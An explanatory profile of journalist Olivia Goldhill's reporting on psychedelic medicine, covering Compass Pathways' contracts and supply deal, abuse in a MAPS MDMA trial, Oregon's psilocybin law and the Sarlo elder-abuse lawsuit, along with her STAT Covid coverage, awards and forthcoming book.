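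The contracts are stronger evidence because they state Compass's terms directly. Quartz obtained three that the company had sent to two academics who wanted its psilocybin. All three let Compass block publication, and two let it do so to protect its "interests of secrecy or commercial interests". John Abramson, a lecturer in health policy at Harvard Medical School, called this "pretty stunning". Abramson had worked as an expert for people suing drug companies, but a 2005 survey of 107 medical-school administrators supports his view. More than 85% of them would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish results. Compass told Quartz that it kept the right to defer publication until it had filed patent claims, a much narrower power than the contracts gave it.

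Talk of a monopoly was mostly about supply. Few laboratories could make psilocybin pure enough for trials, and Compass had an exclusive contract with one of them, Onyx Scientific. In July 2017 Onyx turned away the Usona Institute, a nonprofit that also wanted to test psilocybin for depression, because of that contract. Compass said it had offered to work with Usona. According to Quartz's sources and documents, Compass had offered only to license the drug, at a higher price than academics paid, and had refused to sell it outright.

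Compass had also applied for a British patent on ways of preparing psilocybin, and it later won American patents covering a crystalline form of the drug. But nobody could patent the natural compound, and a handful of other manufacturers had licences to work with it. Compass could therefore delay its competitors and raise their costs, but it did not have a monopoly. David Nichols, a pharmacologist at Purdue University, attributed some of the criticism to "professional envy" of anyone who started a for-profit company in the field.

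Several advisers were more worried about patients. Compass planned to treat 216 people, whereas the only earlier study of psilocybin therapy for depression had 19 patients and no control group. Compass gave its therapists a weekend of in-person training, while the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS), a nonprofit that was testing the drug MDMA, required at least eight days. Bill Richards, a psychologist who helped train the Compass therapists, said their training also included videos, supervision and a period assisting someone experienced.

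The trial eventually included 233 patients. According to results published in 2022, a 25 mg dose reduced depression more than a 1 mg dose after three weeks, but some patients at every dose had suicidal thoughts, showed suicidal behaviour or injured themselves. The treatment had done better than the critics feared, but their concern about careful supervision still looked reasonable.

Distrust of Compass also persisted. More than 100 researchers and advocates had signed a statement supporting open science, and the philanthropist Carey Turnbull told The American Prospect that it was "very suspicious" when the company's founders did not sign.

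### Abuse in an MDMA trial

MAPS deliberately filed no patents, and its training was longer than Compass's, which made Compass look careless. In early 2020, Goldhill wrote about MAPS in Quartz's *Psychedelic therapy has a sexual abuse problem*. MDMA, also known as ecstasy, can produce strong feelings of trust and sexual arousal, so patients who take it with a therapist are unusually vulnerable to sexual abuse.

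Meaghan Buisson, who had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), joined a MAPS trial in Vancouver in December 2014. Her therapists were a married couple, Richard Yensen and Donna Dryer. Yensen had let his psychologist's licence lapse, but MAPS required only one licence per pair, and Dryer had one. In June 2015, after her third MDMA session, Buisson moved to the small island where the couple lived, and they continued to treat her. In a November 2018 civil claim, she accused Yensen of sexual assault and both therapists of unprofessional conduct.

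Yensen did not deny having sex with Buisson. He said she had initiated the relationship and consented to it, and that he had not been her doctor, since both were taking part in a research study. Dryer told Quartz that the claims were "allegations, not established facts". The three settled out of court in June 2019, so no judge ruled on whether there had been an assault.

The dates were less disputed. Yensen said in a court filing that the relationship began in February 2016, and MAPS said it began in late 2015 or early 2016. Buisson had her final evaluation in June 2016, so she was still in the trial on either account. American and Canadian psychologists may not have sex with a client until at least two years after treatment ends, because a client who depends on a therapist cannot meaningfully consent. A licensed psychologist who did what Yensen admitted would probably have lost their licence.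 Yensen was not licensed, so nobody could report him to a licensing body.

Goldhill argued that MAPS had known of the danger. Its head, Rick Doblin, wrote in his 2000 doctoral thesis that the feelings MDMA induces can make patients "more vulnerable to sexual pressure". The consent form for the Vancouver trial listed the risks of dry mouth, fatigue and anxiety, but not this one. MAPS added a warning after Buisson complained and wrote a code of ethics that forbids sexual contact between therapists and participants.

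Jonathan Moreno and Dominic Sisti, medical ethicists at the University of Pennsylvania, thought MAPS had handled the complaint swiftly and transparently, according to Psymposia's *As Legal Psychedelic Therapy Emerges, Ethicists Urge for More Comprehensive Frameworks* (2019). MAPS had published a statement and paid C$15,000 towards Buisson's therapy. Goldhill's later account makes this response look more grudging. Doblin at first refused to issue a statement, and changed his mind after about ten people, including board members of MAPS Canada, drafted their own. MAPS paid the money only once Buisson had waived her right to sue. Doblin said that MAPS was not liable and had paid out of compassion.

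Goldhill's article was mainly about what happened after the drug sessions, but video of a session later raised questions about the treatment itself. Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, reported that the video shows both therapists touching, kissing and restraining Buisson despite many signs that she did not consent. The website also reported that MAPS did not watch the footage until 2021 and eventually admitted that the therapists' behaviour was unacceptable.

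According to The Carlat Report, a psychiatry newsletter, Dryer gave up her medical licence because of the case, while Yensen continued to argue that the relationship was consensual. The newsletter also objected to news coverage that made Yensen sound like an unqualified junior therapist. He had practised psychedelic therapy since the 1970s and had lectured on how to avoid boundary violations in MDMA sessions, so it is doubtful that more training would have protected Buisson. His background supports the demand by several women in Goldhill's article for an independent body to hear complaints.

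In August 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declined to approve MDMA therapy for PTSD, two months after its advisers recommended against it. The quality of the trial evidence was also in question, so it is hard to tell from the decision how much influence Goldhill's reporting had. Mad in America's *Set, Setting, Forgetting* argued that MAPS had left well-known abuse cases from the early years of MDMA therapy out of the risks it described to participants and the FDA.

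### Covid-19 at STAT

Goldhill's first assignment at STAT, in late October 2020, was to cover how companies and government agencies responded to the pandemic. Goldhill called it "the beat of a lifetime", Talking Biz News reported. Quartz, where Goldhill had worked for five years, had tried to abolish beats.

In an early story, Goldhill examined the government's aim of vaccinating 20 million Americans by the end of the year. PBS News' *Olivia Goldhill, STAT* lists it under 8 December, three days before the FDA authorised the first vaccine. Health care providers told her the target might be unrealistic. Health systems in California, Illinois, Wisconsin and Kansas expected to still be giving their own staff first shots in mid-January. By 30 December, fewer than 3 million Americans had received a dose.

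### Oregon's alternative to medicine

Goldhill later returned to psychedelics with *‘It’s Not Medical’*, a STAT feature about the debates in Oregon over how to make the drugs available as therapy without making them part of medicine. Under the law that Oregon voters approved in November 2020, adults aged 21 or over may take psilocybin at a licensed centre, supervised by a licensed facilitator, but can't buy it in a shop and take it home. The law is therefore narrower than New America, a think tank in Washington, suggests when it describes Oregon as the first state to legalise magic mushrooms. Customers don't need a diagnosis, and facilitators don't need a medical qualification.

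Unlike the Compass and MAPS stories, this one concerned a dispute over how to design a system, with no accusations of wrongdoing. Keeping doctors out of the system opens the treatment to people who could never get a prescription, but a facilitator may then have to look after someone with a serious mental illness. Oregon does at least license every facilitator, so a customer with a complaint like Buisson's has somewhere to take it. The state had licensed its first class of facilitators by March 2023, according to an Associated Press story listed in Fortune's *psychedelic mushrooms*.

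### George Sarlo's money

George Sarlo survived the Holocaust, came to the United States as a refugee at 18 and became a wealthy venture capitalist. Later in life he took psychedelics for depression and became a prominent advocate for them. Vicky Dulai, his companion and personal assistant, was a trained psychedelic therapist who helped oversee his drug use, according to court records. A lawsuit in May 2021 alleged that Dulai had exploited the relationship to take more than $4 million from him. STAT also reported an allegation that Dulai had offered to help Sarlo end his life when he was suicidal.

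Dulai said in court documents that the money was a series of gifts and that she had always worked to help and protect Sarlo, according to the opening of Goldhill's article, which Cannabis Law Report reprinted as *MAPS board member & psychedelic therapist allegedly took millions from a Holocaust survivor*. The documents did not address the claim about ending his life, and Dulai's lawyer did not respond to STAT's questions about it.

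Both sides agreed that Dulai had received money from Sarlo but disagreed about whether he had given it freely. That is hard to establish for a depressed man in his eighties who relied on her for care and took mind-altering drugs under her supervision. Donovan Maust, a geriatric psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, saw in the case "a whole new frightening possibility of elder abuse", though a single lawsuit cannot show how often such abuse occurs.

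Dulai was also on the board of MAPS, which told STAT that it had not investigated because nobody had made a credible claim. MAPS opened an inquiry after the article appeared, according to the STAT follow-up excerpted in Zona Medica's *Psychedelic medicine group investigating a board member accused of financial elder abuse*. It is fairly clear that the reporting prompted the inquiry, but an inquiry is not a finding against Dulai. He was still on the board in May 2022, as Cannabis Law Report (2022) complained.

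### Awards, a fellowship and a book

Goldhill was a finalist for an EPPY Award, a prize for digital journalism, in 2021 and for the British Journalism Awards in 2022. Goldhill is also a Jonathan Logan Family Foundation Fellow at New America, whose page on the fellowship lists four selected works: the articles on Compass, the MDMA trial, Oregon and Sarlo.

The list of Goldhill's STAT articles used here includes none about AI in health or mental health, but it is too short to rule one out. The Quartz article on predicting suicide, which Goldhill probably wrote, is the closest earlier piece in subject.

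Goldhill is still at STAT, according to Profile Books. Her book *Empire of the Mind*, previously titled *Psyched*, was still unpublished in early December 2026. Bloomsbury plans to release the American edition on 2 February 2027, about two weeks before the British edition. The date in an earlier Barnes & Noble listing was a week sooner.

Bloomsbury's description of the book presents a conflict between hippies and scientists, who wanted therapy and community support, and billionaire-backed entrepreneurs, who wanted to sell pills. A third group, activists in Oregon, planned to keep psychedelic therapy out of medicine altogether. Goldhill's own reporting is harder to divide into idealists and profiteers, since the nonprofit MAPS failed to warn patients of a danger its head had written about. The book may also be less clear-cut than its description, as the writer Daniel Bergner says in an endorsement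 for the British edition that it exposes "the dark side of the gurus" and research institutions as well as the industry.
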